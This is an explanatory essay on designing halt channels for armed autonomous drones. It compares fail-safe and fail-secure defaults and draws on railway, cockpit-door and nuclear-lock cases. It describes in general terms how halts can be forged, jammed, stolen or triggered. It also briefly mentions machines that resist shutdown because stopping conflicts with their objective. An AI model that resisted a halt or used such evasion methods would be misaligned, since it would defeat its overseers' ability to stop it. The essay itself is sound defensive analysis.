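# Fail-safe, fail-secure and fail-operational design of military halt channels

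## What a halt channel is and how it can be attacked

A halt channel is the equipment, messages and procedures by which an armed force's lawful chain of command stops machines that are already in action. Whoever is holding the radio may not be part of that chain. For most of history, armies could rely on bugles, runners and telephones to stop the fighting, because a person stood behind each weapon and could hear the order. Weapons that keep flying, searching or firing after their operators have released them need a built-in way to be stopped. Their designers must also decide what the weapons do when the channel fails. Safety and security engineers have three established approaches: fail-safe (go to a harmless condition), fail-secure (refuse whatever the system cannot verify) and fail-operational (keep working despite the fault). Engineers developed these approaches mostly for doors, trains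 and aircraft, where failures are usually accidental, but an enemy may deliberately make a halt channel fail.

In an invented case, forty armed drones patrol a stretch of front. Each carries four small missiles and attacks the military vehicles it finds in its sector without human approval for each shot. The two governments agree to a ceasefire starting at noon, and shortly before noon the drones' headquarters sends the order to stop. A jammer somewhere along the front is transmitting noise on the drones' radio frequencies. Headquarters does not know how many drones have received the order.

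At one minute past noon, a drone whose receiver has picked up nothing valid for some time is in the condition engineers call lost link. Noise may have covered the stop order, or the talks may have collapsed at the last minute and nobody sent one. A shell may have hit the transmitter, or a connector in the drone's receiver may have worked loose. The receiver's output may be much the same in all these cases, but the owner would want the drone to stop if noise had covered the order and to fight on if the talks had collapsed. The drone may also receive a false order. If a message telling all forty drones to stop arrives at ten in the morning, at the height of the fighting, it may come from the owner or from the enemy whose vehicles the drones are hunting.

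### The parts of the channel

For a halt order to take effect, a person with authority must first decide to give it. Technical descriptions are most likely to omit this step. The minister who signed a ceasefire may be on an aeroplane when the order is needed, and the duty officer who can reach the drones may have no authority to stop them. The message must then specify which machines are to stop, what they are to stop doing and from when, and it should carry some proof of its origin. It travels over a radio, a satellite, a relay aircraft, or several of these in a row. A receiver on board picks it up and checks it, and a mechanism then carries out the order, for example by cutting the firing circuit or overriding the targeting software. If the halt has to pass through the same software that picks the targets, one fault can disrupt both targeting and the halt, however good the radio is.

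Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, classifies machines by what a person can do once the machine has started. A semi-autonomous machine performs a task and then waits for approval before continuing. A supervised machine continues unless somebody halts it. A fully autonomous machine operates without anyone able to monitor it and intervene in time. The forty drones are supervised because they have a halt channel. While that channel is jammed, they are in effect fully autonomous, even though their software is unchanged.

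Scharre measures the danger by "damage potential", the harm a system could do from when it starts to go wrong until a person corrects it. This depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes, including the time spent on communications and the time a person needs to realize that something is wrong. His extreme case is a weapon that keeps engaging the wrong targets until its magazine is empty. In the invented case, the drones can still fire up to 160 missiles after noon if none of them receives the order, and up to 40 if thirty of the forty drones receive and obey it.

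### What exactly is to stop

People use "halt", "recall" and "stand-down" loosely, but the differences matter when a machine has to carry out the order. A halt immediately stops an activity, in this case attacking targets, and a halted drone may well stay in the air. A recall brings the machine back, but a recalled drone can still shoot on the way home unless the order also covers its weapons. A stand-down lowers a whole unit's readiness over hours or days, as crews leave their posts and take missiles off their launchers, and is addressed mainly to people. An in-flight destruct acts on a munition that has already left its launcher, which the other orders may not affect. The American services' shared list of radio code words, *Multiservice Brevity Codes*, defines "abort" as a call to cease an action, attack, event or mission, so a listener has to tell from context how much to stop.

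In the U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), the field manual for air and missile defence, "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing, and crews must also keep missiles already in flight from hitting if that is technically possible. "Cease engagement" or "cease fire" stops the firing sequence against one target, but missiles in flight may continue. If a crew launched a missile with a 25-second flight time ten seconds before a noon ceasefire, "hold fire" would require them to try to stop it, while under "cease fire" it could strike fifteen seconds after the ceasefire began. The Army normally uses "cease fire" to prevent two weapon systems from engaging the same target, so the order is unsuitable for a ceasefire despite its name. The manual also has an order specifically for automation, "engage hold", which halts the machine itself, but only for one target, by preventing a Patriot or THAAD missile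 system in automatic mode from engaging that target on its own.

### False halts and missed halts

A halt channel can fail in two ways. In a false halt, the force stops although its owner wants it to continue. For example, drones fall idle and an armoured column drives through the sector they were covering. In a missed halt, the force continues although its owner wants it to stop, as when a drone that should have stopped at noon destroys a lorry at half past twelve. A late halt counts as a missed halt until it takes effect. Both errors can happen without an enemy. A flat battery or an absent minister can cause a missed halt, and so could a machine that resists being shut down because stopping conflicts with its objective. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) discusses this resistance as the "stop button problem".

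The most familiar halt channel is the red emergency button on a factory machine. Anyone can press it without a code or rank, and it stops the machine through a short wire to the power supply. This design suits a factory for two reasons. Stopping a press for ten minutes does little harm, so the designer can accept many false halts to avoid one missed halt. Nobody gains from the stop, so the designer does not need to check who pressed the button. Neither assumption holds at the front. When the drones stop, the infantry beneath them loses its cover, and an enemy a few kilometres away wants this to happen and will try to cause it.

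### Four attacks

**Forging** means sending a halt, or a permission to continue, that the machine wrongly accepts as the owner's. In August 2023, hackers triggered an emergency stop on Polish railways by transmitting a signal on railway frequencies, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network* (2023). SecurityWeek reported that the signals halted or delayed about twenty trains and that traffic resumed a few hours later. The stop command had neither encryption nor authentication, according to a Wired report relayed in Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways*, so anyone with a suitable transmitter could send it. Early suspicion fell on Russia, partly because the signals were mixed with a recording of the Russian national anthem, according to Gizmodo's *Poland’s Railways Halted by a Simple Radio Hack*.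 Police then arrested two Polish citizens. These accounts do not establish whether they had a foreign sponsor.

A forger can also target people. In March 2022 a doctored video showed President Zelenskyy of Ukraine apparently telling his soldiers to surrender. Hetzner and Kahn (2022), writing in Fortune, judged that it was sloppy and fooled nobody, and Zelenskyy responded to it himself on Instagram. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) notes that a summary of the message also ran in the news ticker of a Ukrainian television channel, after hackers had reportedly broken into it. A genuine channel therefore carried a false order. Soldiers could check the order against everything else they knew about the war and their president, but a drone's receiver has much less to go on and will stop the drone if the message has the right format and code.

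Message authentication is the standard defence against forging. In its simplest form, the owner and the drone share a secret key. The sender's equipment computes a short tag from the key and the message and transmits the message with the tag. The receiver repeats the computation and discards the message if the tags differ. If an attacker alters the message, the tag no longer matches, and without the key the attacker can only guess the correct tag. With a well-made 128-bit tag, each guess has one chance in 2<sup>128</sup>, or roughly 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, of being right. A counter or time in the message lets the receiver reject a genuine halt that an enemy has recorded and sent again. Authentication therefore prevents forging as long as the key stays secret and the software is sound. It cannot prevent blocking, because it only tests messages that arrive, and no computation on the drone can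 recover the owner's order from noise.

**Blocking** means keeping the owner's messages from arriving, by jamming the link or destroying part of it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) makes the same distinction between spoofing, in which a receiver accepts false data as coming from a trusted source, and jamming, which disrupts communication and can break the pairing between controller and drone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how an adversary might defeat weapons that could fire only after an attack on their operator, and suggest that jamming may be easier than fabricating a valid, authenticated message. They do not measure this, but it is plausible because a jammer only has to keep the message from arriving, while a forger has to get past the authentication check. If they are right, better cryptography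 will push attackers from forging towards blocking.

**Theft of codes or authority** lets the wrong person use a working halt channel. An enemy may capture a headquarters with its keys, an officer may sell them, or plotters may take over the ministry that lawfully issues halts. Their messages pass every check on board because the checks test only whether the sender holds the key. Patell and Guest similarly note that permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, constrain individuals but leave the military as a whole free to launch. An attacker can also target the drone itself. The survey of drone risks notes that an adversary who rewrites a drone's firmware, its built-in control software, can take complete control of it, and the drone then need no longer respond to its owner's halts.

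**Triggering the default** is the least obvious of the four attacks, and it requires no false message or stolen key. Every machine has some default behaviour when it loses its link, even if its designers never considered it, and an attacker who knows that behaviour can trigger it by cutting the link. If the forty drones stop on lost link, jamming them at ten in the morning produces a false halt across the whole front. If they keep attacking, jamming them just before noon produces a missed halt. Human crews have defaults too. A U.S. Army air defence unit that loses all contact with higher headquarters switches to what *FM 3-01* calls autonomous operations, in which its commander takes full responsibility and keeps engaging hostile targets under the existing rules and earlier directives. The commander can at least notice that the other side stopped firing at noon and wonder why.

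A drone's default can depend on its location, the time or its sensor readings, as well as on the radio. A drone may stop when it leaves its sector or when its clock reaches a certain hour, and the survey lists false information about location and time among the ways to deceive a drone into wrong actions. Patell and Guest think that with sensors for radar, seismic signals or emissions, it may be easier to fake a positive reading than to suppress a real one completely. For example, if designers programmed drones to stop whenever they detected an agreed ceasefire beacon on the enemy's side, the enemy could stop them by lighting the beacon when there is no ceasefire.

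### Who gains

| Who | Which error suits them | What they gain | Likely attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy under attack | Usually a false halt | Relief from the drones, and a gap to move through | Forging, or blocking if the drones stop on lost link |
| An insider seizing power | Missed halt | The lawful owner cannot stop the force the insider is using | Theft of codes or authority |
| A third party that wants the war to continue | Missed halt | An attack after noon may wreck the ceasefire | Blocking, if the drones carry on after lost link |
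| Someone who has hijacked the machines | Missed halt | Continued use of them | Theft, followed by shutting out the owner's messages |
| Someone jamming for other reasons | Neither | Nothing from the error itself | Blocking, as a side effect |

The first row includes the word "usually" because, once noon has passed, an enemy that has lost little and wants sympathy abroad may prefer that one of the drones attack, so that the owner appears to have broken the agreement. An owner that wants another hour of fighting can also send its halt late and blame the jammer, and outsiders will find it hard to prove otherwise.

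The last row may well be the most common case at the front. A company in a trench runs a jammer all day because drones have been killing its soldiers. At noon its commander has heard about the ceasefire but does not trust it, and leaves the jammer on. The jamming then blocks the halt order that would have stopped the drones.

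## Fail-safe: stopping when something breaks

A drone needs some response when its receiver picks up only noise, and the most familiar one in engineering is to stop. Engineers call such a design fail-safe. EN 50129, the European standard for the safety of electronic railway signalling, calls a product fail-safe if it enters or remains in a safe state when it fails. A safe state is a condition the machine can enter and stay in without causing the harm its designers want to prevent.

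The engineering term "fail-safe" concerns only what happens after a failure, though in everyday speech it often means "very unlikely to fail". Suppose one railway signal breaks once a century and then shows green while another train is standing on the track, and a second signal breaks once a month and shows red. The first is 1,200 times more reliable, but only the second is fail-safe, because its failures delay trains instead of risking a collision. Fail-safe design turns dangerous faults into inconvenient ones, and it may well increase the total number of faults, since a break in any monitored wire stops the traffic.

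### How a railway fails towards red

A fail-safe railway signal needs an intact wire or a steady current to show "clear". In mechanical signalling, a signalman pulls a lever and a long wire moves the signal's arm to "clear". If the wire snaps, a counterweight swings the arm back to "danger". In electric signalling, a weak current runs along the rails of each section of track to a relay, and the signal can show "clear" only while that current holds the relay closed. When a train enters the section, its wheels connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay opens and the signal turns red. A flat battery, a cut cable and most broken rails also turn the signal red.

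The Great Northern Railway in England used to keep its signals at clear, and signalmen moved them to danger when they needed to stop a train. In January 1876, at Abbots Ripton, snow and ice froze the arms in the clear position. An express ran past them into a coal train, and a second express hit the wreckage. The railway afterwards made danger the normal position. The old signals had counterweights, but nobody had designed them to overcome packed ice, and a design is fail-safe only against the faults its designers considered.

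Train brakes went through a similar reversal. In the simplest air brake, the driver sends compressed air down a pipe to apply the brakes, so a leak leaves the train without them. In the automatic brake that George Westinghouse developed in the 1870s, pressure in the pipe keeps the brakes off. When that pressure drops, a valve on each carriage applies the brakes using air from the carriage's own small tank. This happens when the driver lets air out of the pipe, and also when a hose bursts or a coupling breaks. The train that ran away near Armagh in Ireland in 1889 had a continuous brake that did not come on when the pipe was disconnected. When the crew divided the train on a slope, the rear carriages had only a hand brake to hold them. They rolled back into a following train, and about eighty people died. Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains the same year.

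Even an automatic brake holds a train only while there is air in the tanks, so a train can reach a safe state and later lose it. In July 2013 a driver parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, set too few hand brakes and left a locomotive running to keep up the air pressure. Firefighters shut that locomotive down after it caught fire, the air slowly leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

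The dead-man control extends the principle to the driver, who must keep pressing a handle or pedal. If the driver collapses and lets go, the brakes apply. At Waterfall in Australia in 2003, a driver had a heart attack, the weight of his legs kept the pedal down, and the train derailed at speed. Because a pedal can stay down this way, many trains also require the driver to respond to a prompt at intervals. Weapons with permissions that expire work similarly, since the owner must keep renewing the permission.

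All these devices depend on the fact that a stationary train does little harm, and that a train can stop within a few kilometres from almost anywhere on the line. They also depend on wires snapping because they are old or cold, without anyone gaining from it. More generally, fail-safe design has two premises, that a safe state exists and can be reached, and that failures are accidents rather than choices made by an opponent.

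### Machines with nowhere safe to stop

An airliner at cruising altitude cannot simply stop, as a train can. Its nearest safe state is a runway that may be an hour away, and its engines, controls and instruments have to keep working until it lands. Stopping safely is even harder for a ballistic missile in mid-course, which is coasting above the atmosphere with its engines spent and cannot turn back. It will come down somewhere, and a destruct charge can at most change what comes down and where. Test ranges can use one because they clear the area below in advance.

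Stopping when a sensor fails is sensible for a self-driving supply lorry on a public road. Under artillery fire, stopping still protects a pedestrian in front of the lorry, but it makes the lorry a target. It also endangers the crews behind, because the stationary lorry blocks their way.

A small drone can respond to a fault by hovering, much as a train responds by stopping, but an enemy could exploit this. Behzadan (2017), in *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks*, describes three typical responses to faults. A drone hovers if the fault seems temporary, returns to base if it persists, and destroys itself after something fatal such as capture or a crash. If a drone hovers when it loses communications, an adversary can jam the link to hold it in place, then shoot it down or capture it. An adversary who feeds false readings to a military drone's sensors, so that its software registers a capture,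 can make it destroy itself. Behzadan presents these scenarios in a paper on open research problems and did not test them. Neither attack needs a flaw in the drone, because the attacker only has to create the condition that triggers the designed response.

Hovering also fails as a safe state because a drone can't hover indefinitely. A small drone's battery may last only tens of minutes, after which the drone has to land wherever it is, perhaps on the enemy's side of the line.

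A safe state is usually easier to find for a drone's weapons than for its movement, because the drone can keep its missiles on their rails while it flies, lands or falls. It can enter that state instantly and stay in it indefinitely. But whether holding fire is safe depends on the harm the designers want to prevent. Holding fire prevents an attack on a lorry after a ceasefire, but it may let an armoured column reach the infantry below. A force therefore has to name the harm before it can call any state safe, whereas on a railway the harm is obvious.

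### When somebody wants the stop

How many machines are likely to stop at once depends on whether the failures are accidental. Suppose that each of the forty drones on the front has a one in a hundred chance of losing its link by accident in a given hour, independently of the others. If they all stop on lost link, the owner loses one drone every two and a half hours on average, and the chance that all forty stop within the same hour is one in 10<sup>80</sup>. An enemy who jams the sector can stop all forty in the same hour, whenever he chooses. The reliability figures that justify a fail-safe design against accidents therefore don't predict how often it will stop under attack.

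The Polish rail stoppages of August 2023 exposed this problem. They involved an emergency stop called Radio-stop. When a driver or dispatcher who sees danger transmits its signal, every equipped train that receives it brakes automatically. Trains keep running when they receive no signal, so Radio-stop is not fail-safe if communication is lost. But like a fail-safe system, its design is based on the idea that a stopped train is safe, so its designers left out authentication. Strangers had been triggering it for years. In Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*, Andrzej Bartosiewicz, who heads a Polish association of security officers, said there were several hundred cases a year, which the authorities treated as hooliganism.

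At about 23:30 on Friday 25 August, false signals stopped more than twenty trains around Szczecin in north-west Poland, and traffic resumed at about 02:00, according to CFTS, a Ukrainian transport news site. On Sunday, false signals twice halted traffic on a line in the north-east, stopping four passenger and three freight trains. Over the weekend, false signals stopped or delayed nearly a hundred trains in at least four regions, according to Polskie Radio's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). The track operator told reporters that another 25 passenger trains had stopped by one o'clock the following Tuesday, with an average delay of seven minutes, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

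The Szczecin figure is the time an area took to recover and the Tuesday figure is the delay to each train, so the two do not by themselves show that staff became faster. Ireneusz Merchel, the president of PKP PLK, the state company that runs the tracks, explained in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that the dispatcher immediately contacts the driver to find out whether the alarm really came from that area. If it did not, the trains move again within minutes. However, dispatchers who have cleared a run of false alarms may be too quick to clear a real one, so a campaign of false halts could lead to a missed halt.

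The railway left the signal open mostly because of money and timing. In a statement quoted in Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*, Merchel said that the company had meant to replace the old analogue sets gradually while it installed GSM-R, a new digital radio network. Replacement would cost about 200 million zloty, and train operators would pay most of it. He also defended Radio-stop, crediting it with preventing many dangerous events, and said a false signal usually caused a delay of between under a minute and a quarter of an hour. Yaniv Mallet of the rail security company Cylus told Industrial Cyber that the designers had not seen stopping trains as a concern, and that nobody had planned for someone deliberately stopping them in large numbers. As long as the culprits were hooligans, preventing a few minutes' delay several hundred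 times a year was arguably not worth 200 million zloty.

After August 2023 that calculation no longer held, and Merchel promised to speed up the replacement. In January 2025 Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), Poland's infrastructure ministry, told parliament that PKP PLK had begun replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could handle a harder-to-imitate signal. The company planned to start studying such a signal that year. The ministry said the analogue system could be retired only once GSM-R was running, and it could give no date because the company and its contractor were in mediation over the schedule. GSM-R went into full operation on its first lines, near Warsaw and Gdańsk, on 14 December 2025. Eleven more sections followed in February 2026, for a total of about 1,500 kilometres, according to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce*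 (2026). The company says the new system greatly reduces the risk of an unauthorised alarm. But it covers less than a tenth of the network, and TVN24's *W przyszłym roku pociągi przyspieszą do 250 km/h* (2025) gives 2030 as the forecast completion date. Most Polish lines therefore still use the old signal, more than three years after the Szczecin stoppage.

A court in Białystok convicted the two arrested men, one of them a police officer at the time, over the signals of Sunday 27 August. On appeal, one received a year in prison and the other, who had helped to uncover the facts, a fine of 16,000 zloty. In TVN24's *Po sygnałach radio-stop pociągi nagle stawały. Sąd łagodzi kary*, the appeal judge explains that the court found no direct danger to property because the trains had stopped and the system had worked. He was right that the system had worked, but the defendants had triggered it.

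### Replacing the signal

GSM-R makes it harder to forge a stop, but an attacker could still stop trains by blocking communication. Piotr Combik, a colleague of Bartosiewicz, pointed out to Industrial Cyber in 2023 that the loss of GSM-R communication also triggers emergency braking. He added that one GSM-R control point serves far more trains than a Radio-stop transmitter can reach, so blocking GSM-R would do more damage than forging the old signal.

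An accidental GSM-R failure stopped trains across Germany on the night of 23 June 2026, and staff held them at stations, according to Telegraph India's *Passengers stranded after communication system failure cripples Germany's rail network* (2026). Technicians had replaced a network switch during routine work, and the replacement set off a software error. The error should have triggered an automatic fault report, which would have moved the traffic to a duplicate system, but no report appeared. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ausfall des Funksystems* reports the operator's explanation that staff then had to make the change by hand, after first ruling out a cyberattack. Radio service returned after about two hours. The duplicate system was sound throughout, and part of the delay came from people trying to establish whether the failure was an accident, which a drone with a dead link cannot do.

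Like the old Polish radios, a radio link on American trains has weak authentication, the U.S. cybersecurity agency warned in July 2025 in CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025). A device on the last car exchanges messages with one in the locomotive and can apply the brakes from the rear of the train. The messages carry a checksum, a short number that shows whether interference has garbled them. Because the checksum involves no secret, anyone can compute a correct one for their own message. An attacker could therefore send brake commands that stop a train suddenly or, according to CISA, cause its brakes to fail. The same weakness could produce a false halt or a missed one. CISA had no reports of anyone exploiting it and noted that an attacker could not do so remotely. Siemens, which makes some of the devices, says that the flaw is in the protocol itself and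 that no software fix is planned, while the Association of American Railroads is working on new equipment. The industry had known of the problem for twenty years, according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* (2025).

### An attacker who did not want the shutdown

In the Polish case the attackers wanted the machines to stop, but the attackers of a Middle Eastern plant in 2017 seem to have wanted to prevent a shutdown. According to an FBI notice, they used malware called Triton in June and August of that year against the plant's safety controllers, which are separate computers that start an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The U.S. government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute that supports the country's armed forces. Dark Reading's *Triton Malware Still Targeting Energy Firms* (2022) quotes the FBI as saying that the malware makes safety systems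 stop working or work unsafely. A plant in that condition runs normally, but nothing shuts it down when something goes wrong.

The attackers tripped a controller into a failed safe state, which automatically shut down the plant, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. American agencies reported in CISA's *TTPs of Indicted State Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors Targeting the Energy Sector* (2022) that it stayed shut for several days. The attackers had written their program to return the controller to normal running if the malware failed. This suggests, but does not prove, that they shut the plant down by mistake. If so, the fail-safe design defeated them, because their error sent the plant to its safe state as any other fault would. The owner still lost several days of production, and an attacker who wants only to stop such a plant now knows that crashing a safety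 controller is enough.

### Armed machines that stop on silence

If the forty drones stop attacking when they lose the link, any accidental break between headquarters and the firing circuit makes the affected drones hold their fire, whether the cause is a dead transmitter, a loose connector or a flat battery in the receiver. A third party that wants the war to continue also cannot keep the drones fighting past noon by jamming the halt order, because the jamming itself stops them. As in the Triton case, a fail-safe default works well against somebody who wants the machine to keep running.

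An enemy can stop the drones simply by jamming them, and the harm lasts longer than it does on a railway. A Polish dispatcher could reach the driver by other means and have the train moving within minutes. A halted drone has nobody on board, and the order to resume has to cross the same jammed frequencies, so the drone stays halted and the infantry underneath stays exposed for as long as the jammer keeps transmitting.

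The harm from a false halt depends on where the machines are and what they are doing. For armed robots guarding a depot in peacetime, a false halt is about as harmful as a stopped train, since human guards can take over. Halting when the signal is lost is therefore a reasonable default for these robots, but a poor one for drones that protect infantry under attack.

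## Fail-secure: refusing whatever cannot be verified

Drones that protect infantry need a halt channel that an enemy cannot use against them. Security engineers call this type of design fail-secure, and its simplest example is an electric door lock. A fail-safe lock needs current to stay locked, so a power cut unlocks the door, while a fail-secure lock needs current to unlock, so a power cut leaves the door locked. If a fire burns through the wiring, a fail-safe lock lets people out, but a fail-secure lock could trap them. If a thief cuts the cable, the fail-safe lock lets him in. The designer has to decide which danger the door must guard against before choosing the lock.

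Many buildings avoid the choice between letting people escape and keeping thieves out by putting a plain mechanical handle on the inside of a fail-secure door. The lock then controls only entry, so anyone can leave. This works because the people fleeing and the thief are on opposite sides of the door. A drone's receiver can't separate the owner's halt command from an enemy's forgery this way, because both arrive through the same antenna. It can only test each message and refuse those that fail. In general, a fail-secure system refuses whatever it cannot verify and stays locked.

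### Fail-safe defaults, fail open and fail closed

Computer scientists use "fail-safe" for what a locksmith would call fail-secure. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is that a system should deny access unless a rule expressly grants it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

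Saltzer and Schroeder argued for denying access by default because it exposes mistakes quickly. If a file has a list of people who may read it and an administrator forgets a name, the person left out complains and the administrator corrects the list. If the list instead names the people who may not read the file, a person left off by mistake can read it and nobody notices. This advantage largely disappears with a halt receiver. Nobody sends a halt on an ordinary day, so a receiver that wrongly refuses its owner's orders can go unnoticed until the owner needs it.

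"Fail open" and "fail closed" cause more confusion. A firewall, which filters traffic entering a computer network, fails open if it lets everything through when it breaks and fails closed if it blocks everything. A valve that fails closed also blocks the flow. But a closed electrical circuit carries current, so a firing circuit that fails closed can fire.

Even in the firewall's sense, "fail closed" can mean opposite things for the forty drones. If the designers are guarding the power to stop the drones, a closed system rejects unverified halts and the drones keep attacking. If they are guarding the use of the missiles, a closed system withholds the missiles until it has verified permission, and the drones hold fire. "Deny by default" has the same ambiguity. Designers can be clearer by specifying what the drone does, for example "continues attacking" or "holds fire".

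### A cockpit door with a danger on each side

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors. BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, described the door on Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320, in its report on the crash. The door locked electrically as soon as it closed. To ask for entry, a crew member typed a code on a keypad in the cabin, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit. The pilots could look at a camera picture and unlock the door, but it stayed locked if they did nothing.

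The designers also provided a separate emergency code in case the pilots could not answer. It sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds, and if nobody in the cockpit touched the switch, the door unlocked for five seconds. A hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal this code, so a pilot could block it by moving the switch to "lock", which disabled the keypad for five minutes. Moving the switch again started another five minutes. If the locking system lost power, the door unlocked. The door was fail-safe if the power failed or both pilots were unconscious, and fail-secure against a stranger.

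On 24 March 2015 the captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24, and 29 seconds later the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, according to BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016). The access buzzer sounded at 9:34:31, and a minute later somebody began knocking. The co-pilot kept the door locked until the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps at 9:41:06, killing all 150 people on board. The lock lasted only five minutes at a time, less than the six and a half minutes between the first buzz and the impact, but the co-pilot could renew it at any time.

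The lock worked as intended. Its designers had assumed that the threat would come from outside the cockpit, so they gave whoever was inside final control over entry. The captain commanded the aircraft, but once he was in the cabin, the lock kept him out as it would an intruder. Plotters who seized a headquarters and its keys would have the same advantage over a lawful government, and stronger authentication would only worsen the government's position.

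BEA considered several ways to let a locked-out pilot back in, including a fingerprint reader, a key that a pilot takes when leaving, and a door placed behind the lavatory so that pilots need not enter the cabin. It concluded that each would weaken security or add cost for little or no security benefit. Because it judged hijacking a greater danger than a repeat of the Germanwings crash, it recommended no change to the design. "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides," BEA wrote. European regulators had meanwhile recommended keeping two crew members in the cockpit at all times. BEA thought this would make a pilot's suicide harder but not impossible, and noted that the extra person could also be a security risk.

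### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A fail-secure lock is easier to justify if refusing does little harm. In the early nuclear age, American inspectors found armed aircraft on the runways of allied countries with foreign pilots in their cockpits. At one German airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine, according to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered technical controls on the roughly 7,000 American nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands. This led to the permissive action link, a lock inside the weapon that blocks arming until somebody enters the right code. If a thief takes the bomb or the code is lost, the bomb stays inert. Refusal is therefore also the safe state, at least for preventing an unauthorised nuclear explosion. The designer does not have to choose between fail-safe and fail-secure,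 as the designer of a halt receiver does, because refusing a halt command leaves the weapon firing.

Short codes need a limit on guessing. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so a thief who tries one every ten seconds will find it within 28 hours. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, later four-digit locks accepted only a limited number of attempts and then locked until reset, and the six-digit locks that followed also had a limit. If a six-digit lock allowed five attempts, a thief would have one chance in 200,000. Other mechanisms deal with a thief who tries to take the weapon apart. *Nuclear Command and Control* lists gas bottles that deform the plutonium core, charges that destroy essential components, and a lopsided detonation that scatters plutonium without a nuclear explosion.

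A limit on attempts also lets a saboteur disable the weapon simply by entering wrong codes. For a nuclear weapon this may be acceptable, because the owner can repair a disabled bomb and has others. For a halt receiver it would be a serious mistake, because the enemy could transmit invalid halts from a safe distance until the receiver locked, and it would then reject a genuine halt. The limit is also unnecessary if each message carries an authentication tag too long to guess, because the receiver can then discard invalid messages and keep listening.

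From the late 1970s, nuclear planners also feared that a Soviet strike on the American leadership would leave the arsenal intact but unusable, because nobody alive could authorise its use. Part of the answer was secret sharing, which George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1979. To share the number 40 among three officers, a dealer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 40, such as y = 40 + 7x, and gives each officer one point on it: (1, 47), (2, 54) and (3, 61). Any two officers can draw the line through their points and find 40, but one officer alone has only a single point, and lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Real schemes use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, so that a single point reveals nothing about the secret.

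An owner could protect a halt key in the same way. Suppose an officer holding the only copy has a 50% chance of surviving an attack, and the enemy has a 10% chance of stealing that copy. If the owner splits the key among five officers so that any two can rebuild it, and the same odds apply to each officer independently, the chance that enough officers survive rises to 81%, and the chance that the enemy steals enough shares falls to about 8%. Both figures improve only if the officers are in different places, since one missile on a shared bunker would kill all five.

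Owners who fear being locked out may instead leave the lock open. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based long-range missiles, kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 and lied about it to presidents and defence secretaries. Bellovin (2004) objects in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair confused permissive action links with "use control systems", which are separate locks on the launch of a weapon. If Blair was right about the zeros, the lock, whichever kind it was, would not have stopped anyone who knew that the code was all zeros.

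### When the receiver refuses its owner

A fail-secure halt receiver ignores any halt it cannot verify, much as nuclear bomber crews have been instructed to ignore a stand-down order without valid authentication. A forged halt or jamming therefore cannot stop the forty drones at ten in the morning. The drawback is that any drone unable to verify the ceasefire order at noon keeps fighting.

Jamming is only one way for the owner to be locked out. If a shell destroys the headquarters and the only copy of the key, a reserve headquarters can transmit but cannot produce a valid tag. The key may also expire during a long patrol. If six of the forty drones were in a workshop when the others received a new key, those six, carrying up to 24 missiles between them, will reject the halt. To guard against recorded messages, a drone may accept only messages with a higher counter than the last one. If the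 reserve headquarters' counter has fallen behind, the drone will reject a genuine halt as an old recording. Splinters may also damage the receiver, so that even a valid message has no effect.

According to *pals* (bill, 1998), an unverified mailing-list post whose writer gave no surname, technicians changing the codes on nuclear weapons occasionally loaded the wrong keys. He blamed the loading device's memory and bugs in its software, and wrote that the remedy was to send the weapon back to Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads.

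A related failure in an identification system is better documented. On 22 March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery had sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and received no reply. The Ministry of Defence's official summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), concludes that a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the battery from classifying the Tornado as an enemy missile and firing on it. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had checked the system before the engines started, and the navigator had checked its switches in flight. The battery had also not loaded the codes for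 an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

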